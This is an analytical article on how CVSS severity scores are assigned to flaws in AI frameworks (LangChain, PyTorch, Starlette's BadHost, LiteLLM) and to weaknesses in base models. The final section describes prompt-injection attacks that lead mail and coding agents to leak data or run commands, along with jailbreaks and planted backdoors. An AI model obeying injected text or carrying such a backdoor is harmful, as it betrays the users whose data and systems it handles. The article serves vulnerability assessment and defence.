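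The first four values fit a public web application that accepts structured data from anyone. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564*, a later advisory about some of the same functions, describes such a deployment. The application takes structured input such as JSON from a user or network request, doesn't reduce it to a harmless fixed format, keeps the attacker's nested data intact and then uses an affected function. All four conditions must hold. The LangChain scorers seem to have assumed a similar deployment, and that the attacker doesn't have to log in.

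The impact values have weights of 0.56 for confidentiality, 0.22 for integrity and 0 for availability. The impact sub-score is therefore 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1), or 0.6568. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.887. Both scorers get these figures, and their calculations diverge only at the impact formula:

| Step | NVD, scope unchanged | GitHub, scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 6.42 × 0.6568 = 4.217 | 7.52 × 0.6278 − 0.004 = 4.717 |
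| Impact plus exploitability | 8.104 | 8.604 |
| Multiplied by 1.08 | Does not apply | 9.293 |
| Base score | 8.2 | 9.3 |

Changing the scope adds about 0.5 to the score through the different impact formula and another 0.7 through the multiplier. The assumption about logging in affects the score nearly as much. If everyone who can reach the application has an ordinary account, the NVD's score falls to 7.1 and GitHub's to 8.5.

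Both scorers kept integrity low and availability at none, although the advisory warns, in text Corgea reproduces, that templates written in Jinja2, a text-formatting language, can run any Python code. A scorer who was confident that an attacker could create such a template and get the application to run it would record three high impacts, for a score of 9.8 with scope unchanged. But creating a template doesn't run it, so the scorer would have to assume that the application does. The published values stay within FIRST's limit on imagined consequences. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also rated the flaw's technical impact as only "partial" in the record that GCVE reproduces.

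### Whether the damage crossed a boundary

Neither GitHub nor the NVD explains the scope value in its record, so the reasons have to come from FIRST's rules. The case for a changed scope is probably that stolen secrets, such as an access key for a database or a model provider, work on systems that somebody else controls. Cyata, whose researcher found the flaw, describes it similarly. It compares LangChain with the secret managers that companies use to guard credentials, and warns that the boundary around them collapses when software treats an attacker's data as trusted structure.

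One of FIRST's scope examples partly supports this view. In it, a web application lets users change only the pages under its own installation folder. FIRST counts a flaw that lets a malicious user reach unrelated operating system files as a scope change, because the application enforced its own limits and the attacker got past them. A chat application also limits what users can see, and its environment variables might include secrets that belong to other software.

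The case for an unchanged scope is stronger. LangChain runs inside the host process, which can already read its own environment variables, so the attacker crosses no boundary between the library and the secrets. Scope is also unchanged in FIRST's example of the leaked administrator's password, and FIRST's specification uses stolen passwords and private keys to illustrate a high confidentiality impact. Using a stolen key against another service is a further step, and a scorer who knows only that the key leaked can't be confident it will work there. The key might be restricted to certain addresses or have few permissions.

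FIRST treats shared credentials similarly in its example of SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. The attack usually leaves scope unchanged because the web application and the database share credentials and so belong to the same security scope. A database that serves only one application counts as part of that application even if it has its own access controls. This rule would cover an LLM application's private document store, but not a model provider that serves thousands of customers.

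The NVD's 8.2 therefore seems the better base score. To justify GitHub's 9.3, a scorer would have to name a second authority and give a reason to be confident that the attacker harms something under it. The NVD's score is in the high band and GitHub's is in the critical band, so a company that fixes critical flaws first could fix this bug sooner if its scanner shows GitHub's score. But the bands are less precise than they look, since FIRST says that a combination of metrics its experts expected to rate as high can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

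FIRST's other scope examples suggest how to treat common flaws in AI frameworks. Scope changes if code escapes a sandbox and reaches the machine outside it, just as it does when an attacker breaks out of a virtual machine. It also changes if a flaw in a chat interface runs the attacker's script in another user's browser. A crash that stops only a model server leaves scope unchanged, because FIRST doesn't count users as components. Scope does change if the crash is in a gateway that authenticates requests for several separately controlled model servers and it cuts off access to them.

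### Loading a malicious model file

A trained model is stored as a file, and some file formats can carry code that runs when a program loads the file. A flaw in the loader can give whoever made the file full control of the host process. The attack vector is hard to score because FIRST's guidance on files can support either local or network.

A model loader resembles the document parser that FIRST rates as local, because a researcher may open a model file. It also resembles the image library that FIRST rates as network, because a website may process models that users upload.

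The scorer can settle the matter with two questions about the assumed deployment. One is whether the program that receives the file over the network also loads it, which makes the attack vector network, or leaves that to a separate program, which makes it local. The other question is whether somebody besides the attacker has to do anything. Full impact with unchanged scope gives an impact figure of 6.42 × 0.914816, or 5.873, in every case, so only exploitability varies:

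| Assumed deployment | Vector values | Exploitability | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person downloads a model in a browser, then loads it in a separate program | AV:L, UI:R | 1.835 | 7.708 | 7.8 |
| A program downloads and loads whichever model a person selects | AV:N, UI:R | 2.835 | 8.708 | 8.8 |
| A service automatically loads any model that a stranger uploads | AV:N, UI:N | 3.887 | 9.760 | 9.8 |

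All three cases assume low attack complexity and no required privileges. Each exploitability figure is 8.22 × 0.77 × 0.85 multiplied by the weights for attack vector and user interaction. Those weights are 0.55 and 0.62 for the local case, 0.85 and 0.62 for the middle case, and 0.85 and 0.85 for the upload service.

In a fourth deployment, which is easy to overlook, one program saves uploaded models to disk and a separate scheduled job loads them. Under FIRST's guidance on separate components, the attack vector is local, but no user has to act, so the score is 8.4. The attacker's task is the same as with the upload service that scores 9.8, and the scores differ only because of how the developer split the work between programs. This gives a library's scorer another reason to state exactly which deployment the score assumes.

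Scorers should also not assume a second vulnerability to justify a network value. Suppose a flawed loader reads only files in a protected folder, and a separate bug in a web server lets strangers write to that folder. FIRST allows an analyst to publish a score for the whole chain, combining the easier exploitability of the web server bug with the greater impact of the loader flaw. The analyst should list both flaws and their individual scores alongside the chain's score. The loader's own score should still leave out the web server bug.

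### The published scores for PyTorch

PyTorch's function for loading models, `torch.load`, has a safety option, `weights_only`, that is supposed to load a model's numbers without running any code. In versions before 2.6.0, CVE-2025-32434 let a malicious file run commands even with the option on. GCVE's *PyTorch* (2025) lists two scores for the flaw. The NVD gave it 9.8 under CVSS 3.1, with the attack vector set to network and user interaction set to none. GitHub gave it 9.3 under CVSS 4.0, with the same two settings and high impact on the vulnerable system.

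Both scores fit the same deployment, a service that loads strangers' files automatically. The numbers differ because the two versions calculate scores differently. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists 9.3 and 9.8 together, which a reader could mistake for a disagreement. The PyTorch flaw's 9.3 also isn't comparable with LangChain's, because GitHub scored LangChain under version 3.1 for stolen secrets and a crossed boundary, and PyTorch under version 4.0 for full control of the host process.

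Other scorers assumed a different deployment, in which somebody has to act for the attack to work. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU109603 Deserialization of Untrusted Data in PyTorch* (2025) describes an attacker who tricks a victim, and records active user interaction in its version 4.0 vector. In January 2026 another flaw appeared in the code behind the same `weights_only` option. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) scores it 8.8, with a network attacker and required user interaction. The later flaw corrupts memory and might not always lead to code execution, but that doesn't affect whether a person has to choose the file.

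The assumption behind 9.8 fits the library rule better. According to OSV's *PyTorch*, the project's documentation treated loading with `weights_only=True` as safe, so a developer who built a service to accept models from strangers could have relied on the option in good faith. Such services are probably much rarer than people who load models by hand, but the rule is to score the worst ordinary use, not the most common one. The same reasoning would raise the January 2026 flaw to 9.8 if the documentation still recommended the option for untrusted files. A scorer who thinks almost nobody runs such a service could defend 8.8.

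The local score of 7.8 would suit a desktop tool that opens only saved files. It's too low for PyTorch as a whole, because many programs that use PyTorch also download the models they load. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-32434 torch* lists a version 3.1 vector with high complexity, a low impact on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability, which gives an even lower score of 3.7. That vector doesn't seem to fit any deployment. It's probably a mistake, because the same entry rates the flaw critical and gives a version 4.0 vector with three high impacts.

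### The host application under version 4.0

Version 4.0 has no equivalent of the short formula above. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the scores come from experts' comparisons of groups of vectors, with adjustments intended to stay within the uncertainty of the experts' ranking. Version 4.0 also removes the scope metric, so the scorer of a library has to decide whether the host application is part of the vulnerable system or a subsequent system.

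A narrow reading of "vulnerable system", which counts only the library and treats the application as a subsequent system, is hard to apply when the library runs inside the application's process. PyTorch has no secrets that an attacker could steal separately from the program that loaded it, and it stops when that program stops. The scorer would have to leave the impacts on the vulnerable system nearly empty or enter the same harm for both systems. Entering it twice would raise the PyTorch flaw's score from 9.3 to 10.0 without describing any extra damage.

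It makes more sense to treat the host application as part of the vulnerable system. FIRST expects a system to have its own security policies, but a library inside a process usually shares the application's. Thousands of applications may use the published package, but each running copy serves only the process that loaded it, so the scorer can treat that copy and its host as one system, like FIRST's smart speaker and its database. GitHub's vector for PyTorch is consistent with this, with high impact on the vulnerable system and none on subsequent systems, even though the attacker's code would run in somebody else's application.

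The application becomes a subsequent system when a real boundary separates it from the flawed component. For example, an application might run a model loader in a sandbox that can't access the application's files. Code execution inside the sandbox would affect only the vulnerable system. If the flaw also let the attacker escape the sandbox, the scorer would record the harm to the application under the subsequent-system metrics. A remote database or another company's model service would also be a subsequent system, but the scorer should record an impact there only when confident that the attacker can cause it.

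With this, the scorers could still have disagreed about LangChain, but readers would have known which harm they disagreed about. Under version 3.1, a scorer who marks scope as changed still enters only one set of impacts, so readers can't tell from GitHub's vector whether the high confidentiality impact refers to the application's secrets or to another service's data. Under version 4.0, the stolen keys would count as a high confidentiality impact on the vulnerable system. A scorer who believed that the attacker could also use those keys to read another service's data would have to record that as a separate impact on a subsequent system.

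## Scoring a framework flaw that matters only through the application's code

LangChain's serialization flaw and PyTorch's loading flaw cause harm inside the library once an attacker's data reaches it. Other framework flaws only give the application a wrong result, and the harm depends on how the developer's code uses it. One example is CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in Starlette that its discoverers named BadHost. Scorers agreed on how it works, but their ratings ranged from medium to critical.

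### How the two addresses came apart

A web request contains its address in two parts. The first line has the path, which identifies a page or function on the site. A separate line, the Host header, has the site's name. The client writes both, so an attacker can put anything in them.

Starlette uses the path in the request's first line to choose which function to run, a step called routing. It also reconstructs the full address for the application by joining the Host header to the path and then splitting the result back into parts. X41 D-Sec, the security company that found the flaw, explains the problem in *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* (2026). Before version 1.0.1, Starlette did not reject Host headers containing characters that the HTTP standard forbids there. An attacker could use a malformed header to shift the point where the host name ended and the path began, so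 that the reconstructed address had a different path from the one Starlette had used for routing.

This mismatch is harmless by itself, but it becomes dangerous when an application's middleware (code that inspects each request before the chosen function runs) uses the reconstructed path to decide whether a visitor needs to log in. An attacker can then request a protected page, and the middleware lets the request through because the reconstructed path belongs to a page that requires no login. Starlette then runs the protected function.

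An application that checks the routed path, or attaches the login check to the function, doesn't have this problem. A reverse proxy (a server that receives requests first and passes them on) also stops the attack if it rejects malformed Host headers. According to OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026), nginx, Apache and Cloudflare reject the demonstration request by default.

X41 D-Sec found the flaw during an audit of vLLM managed by OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges security audits of open-source software. vLLM's operators can require an API key from every user. An attacker could use the server without one because the key check took the path from Starlette's reconstructed address, according to the vLLM maintainers' advisory reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026). vLLM fixed this in version 0.22.0 and has its own record for it, CVE-2026-48746.

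### The published ratings

GitHub, the CNA that issued the Starlette record, scored the flaw 6.5 in CVE Program's *Starlette has missing Host header validation that poisons request.url.path* (2026). X41 D-Sec gave it 7.0 under CVSS version 4.0. Cybersecurity Help's *Fedora 43 update for python-starlette* (2026) also uses version 4.0 and rates it medium. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) lists vLLM's flaw at 9.1.

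All four vectors have a network attacker, low attack complexity, no required privileges and no user interaction. They differ on the harm, and the two version 4.0 vectors also differ on attack requirements:

| Scorer or record | CVSS version | Attack requirements | Impacts above none | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, for Starlette | 3.1 | Not in this version | Low confidentiality, low integrity | 6.5, medium |
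| Cybersecurity Help, for Starlette | 4.0 | None | Low confidentiality and integrity, vulnerable system | Medium |
| X41 D-Sec, for Starlette | 4.0 | Present | High confidentiality and integrity, subsequent systems | 7.0, high |
| vLLM's own record | 3.1 | Not in this version | High confidentiality, high availability | 9.1, critical |

The gap between 6.5 and 9.1 comes entirely from the impact metrics, because exploitability is 3.887 and scope is unchanged in both version 3.1 vectors. Two low impacts give an impact sub-score of 1 − (0.78 × 0.78), or 0.3916, which adds 2.514 to the total. Two high impacts give 1 − (0.44 × 0.44), or 0.8064, which adds 5.177.

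X41 D-Sec assumed much more harm than GitHub did, although its 7.0 looks like a compromise between those scores. It recorded two high impacts, both in subsequent systems, treating Starlette as the vulnerable system and the application as separate. But Starlette runs inside the application's process, so by the same reasoning as for PyTorch, the application is part of the vulnerable system. Recording the two high impacts there instead would make the flaw critical.

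X41 D-Sec also set attack requirements to "present", probably because the attack works only if the application trusts the reconstructed address and no proxy blocks the header. On the strict reading of FIRST's rules, neither condition justifies that value. The scorer has already assumed that the application uses the framework in the vulnerable way, and a proxy at one site belongs in that site's environmental score.

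The "critical" label for the Starlette flaw has less support than its wide circulation suggests. SecWest's *BadHost* attributes the label to the discoverers but gives no vector, and X41 D-Sec's own advisory rates the flaw high. Red Hat's labels are also inconsistent. The CVE Program record shows Red Hat's severity as "Critical" in an entry from the end of June 2026, beside the same 6.5 vector that GitHub used. Red Hat's own page, *CVE-2026-48710*, gives the same vector but rates the impact moderate.

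### How much of the harm belongs in the library's score

OSTIF complained that the Starlette rating "severely understates" the flaw's severity downstream. SecWest made the same complaint and added that the advisory treated the flaw only as a mismatch of text inside the library. Their pages share long passages almost word for word, so the two assessments are not independent.

SecWest's description of the 6.5 can't be quite right. A mismatch between two paths doesn't leak or change anything by itself, so a scorer who looked only at the library would have set all three impacts to none and published a score of 0. GitHub's low impact ratings already assume an application that makes security decisions from the reconstructed path, so the dispute is about what that application keeps behind its login check.

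The first question under FIRST's library rule is whether informed people would consider such an application ordinary, and there is fairly good evidence that they would. X41 D-Sec found the pattern in several popular open-source projects, and vLLM's developers had used it for their own key check. Starlette gives middleware the reconstructed path as `request.url.path`, which a developer would naturally expect to be the path the visitor requested.

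Nobody has published a count of the applications that use the pattern, and many don't. Red Hat rated the flaw low in several of its own products. One enforces logins by another method, and another contains Starlette only through a client library that never accepts requests. Each product therefore needs its own score, but the vulnerable use is still a reasonable assumption because FIRST's test doesn't require most applications to share it.

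The maintainer, Marcelo Trylesinski, disagrees. He argues in *CVE-2026-48710* that the vulnerability came from how people built and deployed applications. He points out that Starlette never offered path-based authorization as a feature and that its router always picks the correct function. He also cites another developer, Giovanni Barillari, who commented in the advisory's discussion thread that nobody should base authorization on a request's path. Capital letters, trailing slashes and encoded characters can all make the text a developer checks differ from the request the server handles.

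This is sound engineering advice, but FIRST's wording gives little reason to lower the score because of it. The exception for misuse covers configurations that conflict with documented guidance, and a comment in an advisory thread comes too late to guide the people who wrote the code. FIRST also doesn't excuse a library because the application made a careless choice. In its image-conversion example, the scorer assumes that programs pass strangers' images to the library without checking them.

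A better argument for a low score is that the application's check is a second vulnerability, which the library's scorer should leave out. Although vLLM's separate CVE record seems to support this argument, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) attributes the flaw to the web servers beneath Starlette and Starlette's trust in them. If the check would have worked had the library returned the right path, the application was using the library in an ordinary way, and the harm counts toward the library's score. If the check also fails when somebody adds a trailing slash, the application has its own flaw, which belongs in its own record.

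FIRST limits the scored impact to what the scorer is confident an attacker can achieve, which rules out the worst items on OSTIF's list. That list includes making the server send requests to internal systems, and running code where the protected function executes tools or loads plug-ins. Both depend on what a particular function does. Someone scoring the Starlette flaw can be confident only that the attacker reaches functions the developer meant to protect. SecWest itself calls the flaw "a primitive, not an outcome", which is a good reason to leave code execution out of the shared score.

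Even with that limit, GitHub's low impacts seem too mild. In version 3.1, a low confidentiality impact means the attacker can't control what information leaks, or the loss is limited. With BadHost, the attacker chooses which protected function to call. An ordinary application might use the check to protect administration pages where a visitor could read secrets and change settings. That would justify high confidentiality and integrity impacts and no availability impact, for a score of 9.1. vLLM's record has the same score, but with a high availability impact instead of a high integrity impact.

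On balance, 9.1 fits the instruction to assume the worst reasonable implementation better than 6.5 does. The choice between low and high impacts remains a judgment, because FIRST has no worked example of a library that defeats an application's access check. A defender of 6.5 could argue that the library's scorer doesn't know what any application keeps behind its login, much as the scorer in FIRST's password example doesn't know where the attacker could use the password. But using a stolen password is a further step, while getting past the login check is the immediate result of this attack. GitHub's description already identifies the vulnerable use, and one more sentence about what the check was assumed to protect would have made the disagreement much easier to follow.

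vLLM's 9.1 is open to question as well. Its CVE description mentions only that an attacker can use the API without a key. A stranger who can send unlimited requests may well tie up the server, which would support a high availability impact. The high confidentiality impact is harder to explain, because access to a model doesn't by itself reveal other users' data. With confidentiality set to low, the score would be 8.2. A scorer could keep it high for a private model whose answers disclose secrets, but the description mentions no such case. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), last changed in July, lists the version 4.0 score as pending, so there is no vLLM score on the scale that X41 D-Sec used.

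### Combining two flaws into one score

The most serious published attack using BadHost also needs CVE-2026-42271, a flaw in LiteLLM. LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards an organisation's requests to model providers and stores the keys for those providers. The flaw is in two functions that test a connection to a server using MCP, a protocol through which AI agents call outside tools. LiteLLM runs any command included in the configuration passed to these functions on its own machine. Only someone with a valid LiteLLM key was supposed to be able to call these functions.

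FIRST calls scoring such combinations vulnerability chaining. It offers chaining as guidance for analysts, and CVSS has no metric for it. The combined score takes its exploitability from the flaw that lets the attacker in and its impact from the flaw that does the final damage, as with the model loader and the web server bug. Chaining works only if the first flaw gives the attacker what the second one requires.

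In the example in FIRST's version 3.1 user guide, one flaw requires an account on the machine and gives full control, which scores 7.8. The other lets a remote attacker run code with low impact if a user cooperates, which scores 6.3. Exploiting the second flaw gives the attacker the local access that the first one needs. The chain therefore lets a remote attacker with no privileges cause three high impacts if a user cooperates, which scores 8.8.

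BadHost and the LiteLLM flaw fit together in the same way. The security company Brandefense reports scores of 8.8 under version 3.1 and 8.7 under version 4.0 for the LiteLLM flaw. The 8.8 matches a network attack by someone with low privileges and three high impacts. BadHost removes the need for a key:

| Flaw | Privileges required | Impacts | Version 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadHost in Starlette | None | Low confidentiality and integrity | 6.5 |
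| Command injection in LiteLLM | Low | All three high | 8.8 |
| Both together, scope unchanged | None | All three high | 9.8 |

The original report of the chain, Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026), rates it 10.0. Horizon3.ai, a security testing company, confirmed that an attacker without credentials could run commands as the LiteLLM process. It gives no vector and doesn't state the CVSS version. (The sentence with the score runs straight into a stray phrase about Gitea, an unrelated program, so the text may have come partly from another page.)

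Under version 3.1, a 10.0 requires a changed scope. Horizon3.ai lists theft of the model providers' keys and movement into connected systems among the consequences. But as with LangChain's stolen secrets, reading the keys harms only the gateway. Version 4.0 has the same problem, because three high impacts on LiteLLM alone score 9.3. The chain is critical, but 9.8 is better supported than 10.0.

Neither score should replace the 6.5 in Starlette's record. The chain depends on a command injection flaw that Starlette's maintainers didn't write and that most Starlette applications don't contain. Brandefense notes that the NVD scores the two flaws separately, so neither record contains the chain's score.

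Fixing either flaw breaks this chain but leaves the other flaw in place. Strangers might still reach other protected functions if operators upgrade only LiteLLM, and anyone with a valid key can still run commands on the gateway if they upgrade only Starlette. Horizon3.ai therefore tells operators to upgrade both.

### From disclosure to exploitation

X41 D-Sec identified the flaw on 27 January 2026 and contacted Starlette on 4 February. In *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*, another researcher, nic-lovin, describes reporting it the same month. The maintainers proposed a patch on 1 March and released it on 21 May, and X41 D-Sec published its advisory the next day. vLLM's advisory followed on 16 June and its CVE record on 22 June. In the weeks before that record, a vLLM operator looking for a CVE score would have found the 6.5 for Starlette and nothing for vLLM itself.

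SecWest criticises the disclosure for the long wait between the proposed patch and its release, and for the lack of a warning to the many projects that depend on Starlette. Trylesinski replies that X41 D-Sec first gave unpaid maintainers a deadline of about a month, though it withdrew the deadline when they objected. He also says the company later suggested publishing before a fix was available. But he accepts OSTIF's description of the flaw as a "responsibility gap", in which thousands of projects would have had to protect themselves if Starlette had not changed.

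On 26 May, only five days after the patch's release, OSTIF cited slow uptake as one reason for publishing more details, but it gave no figures. Red Hat's updates are better evidence of how long patching took. The CVE Program record listed seven Red Hat security advisories for the flaw at the end of June, and by 1 October GCVE's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026) listed sixteen. Many products contain their own copies of Starlette, and their makers have to rebuild each product. Debian's *CVE-2026-48710* shows that the Linux distribution issued a security update for newer releases but left an older one unfixed, calling the flaw a minor issue.

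On 27 May, CISA recorded no known exploitation of the Starlette flaw and judged that attackers could not automate the attack. On 8 June, Brandefense reports, CISA added the LiteLLM flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* also describes attackers using the command injection against honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to observe attacks.

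CISA added the Starlette flaw itself on 2 September, one of seven additions that day according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The entry, which GCVE reproduces, has a due date of 16 September for the fix. According to the entry, attackers could combine the flaw with CVE-2026-42271. The listing confirms that attackers exploited BadHost, but not that they used Horizon3.ai's chain.

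The next day, CISA updated its assessment to list the flaw as actively exploited and the attack as automatable, but left the technical impact at "partial". None of this proves 6.5 was too low when GitHub published it, because exploitation doesn't count toward a base score. The case for a higher base score is the access an attacker gains in an ordinary application, which was already clear in May.

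## Scoring weaknesses in the base model itself

BadHost does no harm until an application trusts the wrong path. Most weaknesses in a base model likewise depend on the application to cause harm, because the model only produces text and the application determines how that text is used. Unlike with BadHost, people also disagree about whether a weakness in a model is a vulnerability.

### Separating the weights from the code around them

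A published model is usually a bundle of files containing the weights, which are the numbers learned in training, along with code and settings. These include a loader, which reads the weights into memory, and a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the model's input format. Flaws in the code and settings are ordinary software flaws. If a malicious file runs commands while a program loads it, or a template engine executes code hidden in a template, the scorer can apply the library rule, as for PyTorch.

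In NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, the company points out that converting a model to a safe file format, or switching frameworks, removes the risk from malicious model files. This suggests a simple test. A weakness in the weights would survive both changes, because the numbers stay the same. Four kinds of weakness pass that test:

- **Susceptibility to prompt injection.** The model follows instructions in text that it should only read, such as an email it is summarising.
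- **Refusals that users can bypass.** A user finds wording, known as a jailbreak, that gets the model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse.
- **Memorised private data.** The model can repeat passages from its training data, including personal details or passwords.
- **Planted backdoors.** Somebody tampered with the training so that a secret trigger makes the model misbehave.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes "jailbreak" from "prompt injection", terms people often use interchangeably. The difference matters for scoring because the person who types a jailbreak is usually the model's own user, while a prompt injection can come from a stranger whose text reaches a model working for somebody else, whose data the attacker can then steal.

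### What the CVE Program allows

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. CNAs must not decide whether to assign a CVE ID solely because the product uses AI, so flaws in models are not automatically included or excluded.

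The rules also favor accepting borderline cases. If a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, and a CNA that can't decide after an honest effort should assign an ID. A developer could therefore probably record a weakness in its own model. The more specific rules lead to different results for the four weaknesses.

Under the CVE Program rule most relevant to bypassed refusals, CNAs should not treat bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection or exploit mitigation technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. The CVE Program doesn't say whether a trained refusal is such a technique, but it resembles one, since it stops many harmful requests and no developer can guarantee that it stops them all. If refusals do fall under this rule, one more successful jailbreak would not qualify for a CVE ID.

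Prompt injection falls more naturally under the rule for products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, the CNA must assign a separate ID to each product that uses it insecurely. If there is no secure way, the CNA must assign a single ID. A CNA that isn't sure should assign separate IDs. For a base model, the assignment therefore depends on whether a developer can use the model securely on text from strangers.

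NVIDIA argues that developers can defend against prompt attacks, and compares them with SQL injection, where the fault lies with the application that passes an attacker's commands to the database. The comparison is only partly right, because a language model lacks a database's reliable way of keeping data apart from commands. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of flaw, has an entry for prompt injection, and the description in CIRCL's *CWE-1427* says that a model often has no way to tell malicious prompt text from legitimate instructions. An application developer therefore can't clean the input as they would for a database.

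The developer can still limit what the model can do after reading the input. An application that gives the model no secrets and no tools, or that checks every proposed action against a fixed list, remains safe even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. Because the model can be used securely in this way, the IDs belong to the applications, although these limits rule out some useful products. The catalogue's guidance supports this conclusion. CIRCL reproduces an instruction to use the entry only for mistakes in how software builds a prompt, and notes that jailbreaking may have a different root cause.

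NVIDIA makes the same argument about memorised data, but less convincingly. It treats the leak as normal behaviour that the surrounding system should control, and suggests query monitoring and differential privacy as remedies. Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any single record can influence the weights, so only whoever trains the model can apply it. The developer of a downstream application usually can't see the training data either. If a model repeats a working password to anyone who asks in the right way, the loss of confidentiality comes from that model's weights, and the CVE Program's definition doesn't exclude it.

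Planted backdoors are the clearest case for a CVE record. CNAs may treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability, and NVIDIA, which opposes CVE records for models in nearly every other case, accepts that a deliberately backdoored model may warrant one. The poisoned weights are a specific file that users can find and replace. Products that contain the same weights would probably share one CVE ID, as products with the same vulnerable code do.

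More detailed guidance may follow. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook from its AI working group, which formed in August 2024 according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. The group told the board that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

CERT/CC records more flaws than the CVE Program's rules would suggest. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), published in January, describes a jailbreak that relied on questions about a historical period. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), published in April, describes jailbreaks that worked with nearly the same wording on eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. CERT/CC called these jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" and gave them neither a CVE ID nor a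 CVSS score. DeepSeek, one of the eight developers, replied that it considered the report a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. One part of the April note lists DeepSeek as affected by the first of the two jailbreaks, while another lists it as not affected.

By November, CERT/CC was also attributing some weaknesses to applications. Its *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (2025) concerns Retell AI, a service for building voice agents on OpenAI's models. Attackers could use the agents for large-scale phishing. CERT/CC blamed the excessive permissions Retell AI gave the agents and did not name a flaw in OpenAI's models.

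### One weakness in three deployments

Suppose a general model is susceptible to prompt injection, and three developers build applications on the same weights. The scores below use CVSS version 3.1. In all three applications, a stranger can carry out a low-complexity attack over a network without an account or anybody else's help, and scope is unchanged. Only the impacts differ:

| Application | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Score |
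|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | None | None | None | 0.0 |
| Mail assistant | High | None | None | 7.5 |
| Agent with a command shell | High | High | High | 9.8 |

The chatbot answers questions from anyone on the internet. It has no tools, no memory that other users share, and nothing confidential in its hidden instructions. An attacker can make it ignore those instructions, but this affects only the attacker's own session. Natanzi and Tang likewise say that the damage from a leaked prompt depends on whether the developer put credentials or private data in it.

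The mail assistant automatically reads each incoming message, can search its owner's mailbox and can fetch web addresses. An attacker sends an email with instructions to find private messages and include their text in a web address the attacker controls. The assistant can't change or delete mail, so the attack affects only confidentiality. Scope stays unchanged because the assistant uses its owner's normal access to the mailbox. If the attack worked only after the owner asked the assistant a question, a strict scorer would set user interaction to "required", which lowers the score to 6.5.

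The third application is a coding agent that reads bug reports from strangers and runs commands without waiting for approval. An attacker who controls its commands can read, change or delete everything its account can access. A sandbox wouldn't necessarily lower the impacts, because the agent usually needs the files its owner cares about. If the sandbox held only disposable copies and no keys, all three impacts might be low, which would give a score of 7.3.

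FIRST's image-library flaw scored 0 in some products because attackers couldn't reach it. The chatbot's weakness also scores 0, even though an attacker can reach and exploit it, because the application has nothing for the attacker to take. A scorer who knows only that prompt injection works on a model therefore knows almost nothing about how severe the injection is.

A bypassed refusal would also score 0 in the chatbot. Weapon-making instructions that a user extracts may endanger other people, but CVSS measures only harm to the chatbot's data or service. Some scorers might count the broken safety policy as a low integrity impact and arrive at 5.3. Natanzi and Tang avoid the problem by adding safety, fairness and other objectives to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but CVSS has no base metrics for the added objectives.

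### When every model gets the same score

FIRST's library rule also covers "similar" components, and a base model is similar in that it ends up in many products. If the rule applies, the reasonable worst case for a general model is now an agent with a command shell. Natanzi and Tang list coding environments and agents that execute code among the places where developers increasingly use these models.

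Nearly every general model would then score 9.8 for prompt injection, because each is susceptible to some degree and developers build agents on all of them. The score would be accurate in the sense that nobody should give any of these models a shell and a stranger's text without other protection. But it wouldn't help anyone choose between two models or help an operator decide which one to replace. A library score is useful partly because most libraries don't have the flaw. NVIDIA asks whether a proposed record would help users identify and fix a problem in one particular model or would only restate a class of attacks that works on all of them, and a record for prompt injection would plainly do only the latter.

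Developers train models to resist injection, with varying success, so a scorer could restore some differences by setting attack complexity to high for the more resistant models. That would lower the shell agent's score from 9.8 to 8.1 and the mail assistant's from 7.5 to 5.9. Version 3.1 might allow this, since it treats race conditions the same way, and resistance training arguably also counts as a defence under version 4.0's narrower metric. But under version 4.0, the change would lower a 9.3 only to 9.2.

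The metric has just two values, and nobody has set the success rate at which one becomes the other. Measured rates contain more information, but they're hard to turn into severity because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

At a success rate of 10 percent, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of getting through. At 1 percent, the attacker needs 230. This tenfold difference matters a good deal if somebody has to approve each attempt or an alarm goes off after the first few, but much less if the attacker can send 230 emails overnight. These figures are correct only if attempts are independent, and real attempts are not, because an attacker who learns what fails can improve the next message.

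A success rate also depends on the attacks the testers chose, the instructions the application gives the model, and any filters around it, so a rate measured in one application may not hold in another. If developers agreed on a shared set of attacks and one standard test application, buyers could compare models by their success rates. The rates would be more informative reported alongside the CVSS score than factored into it.

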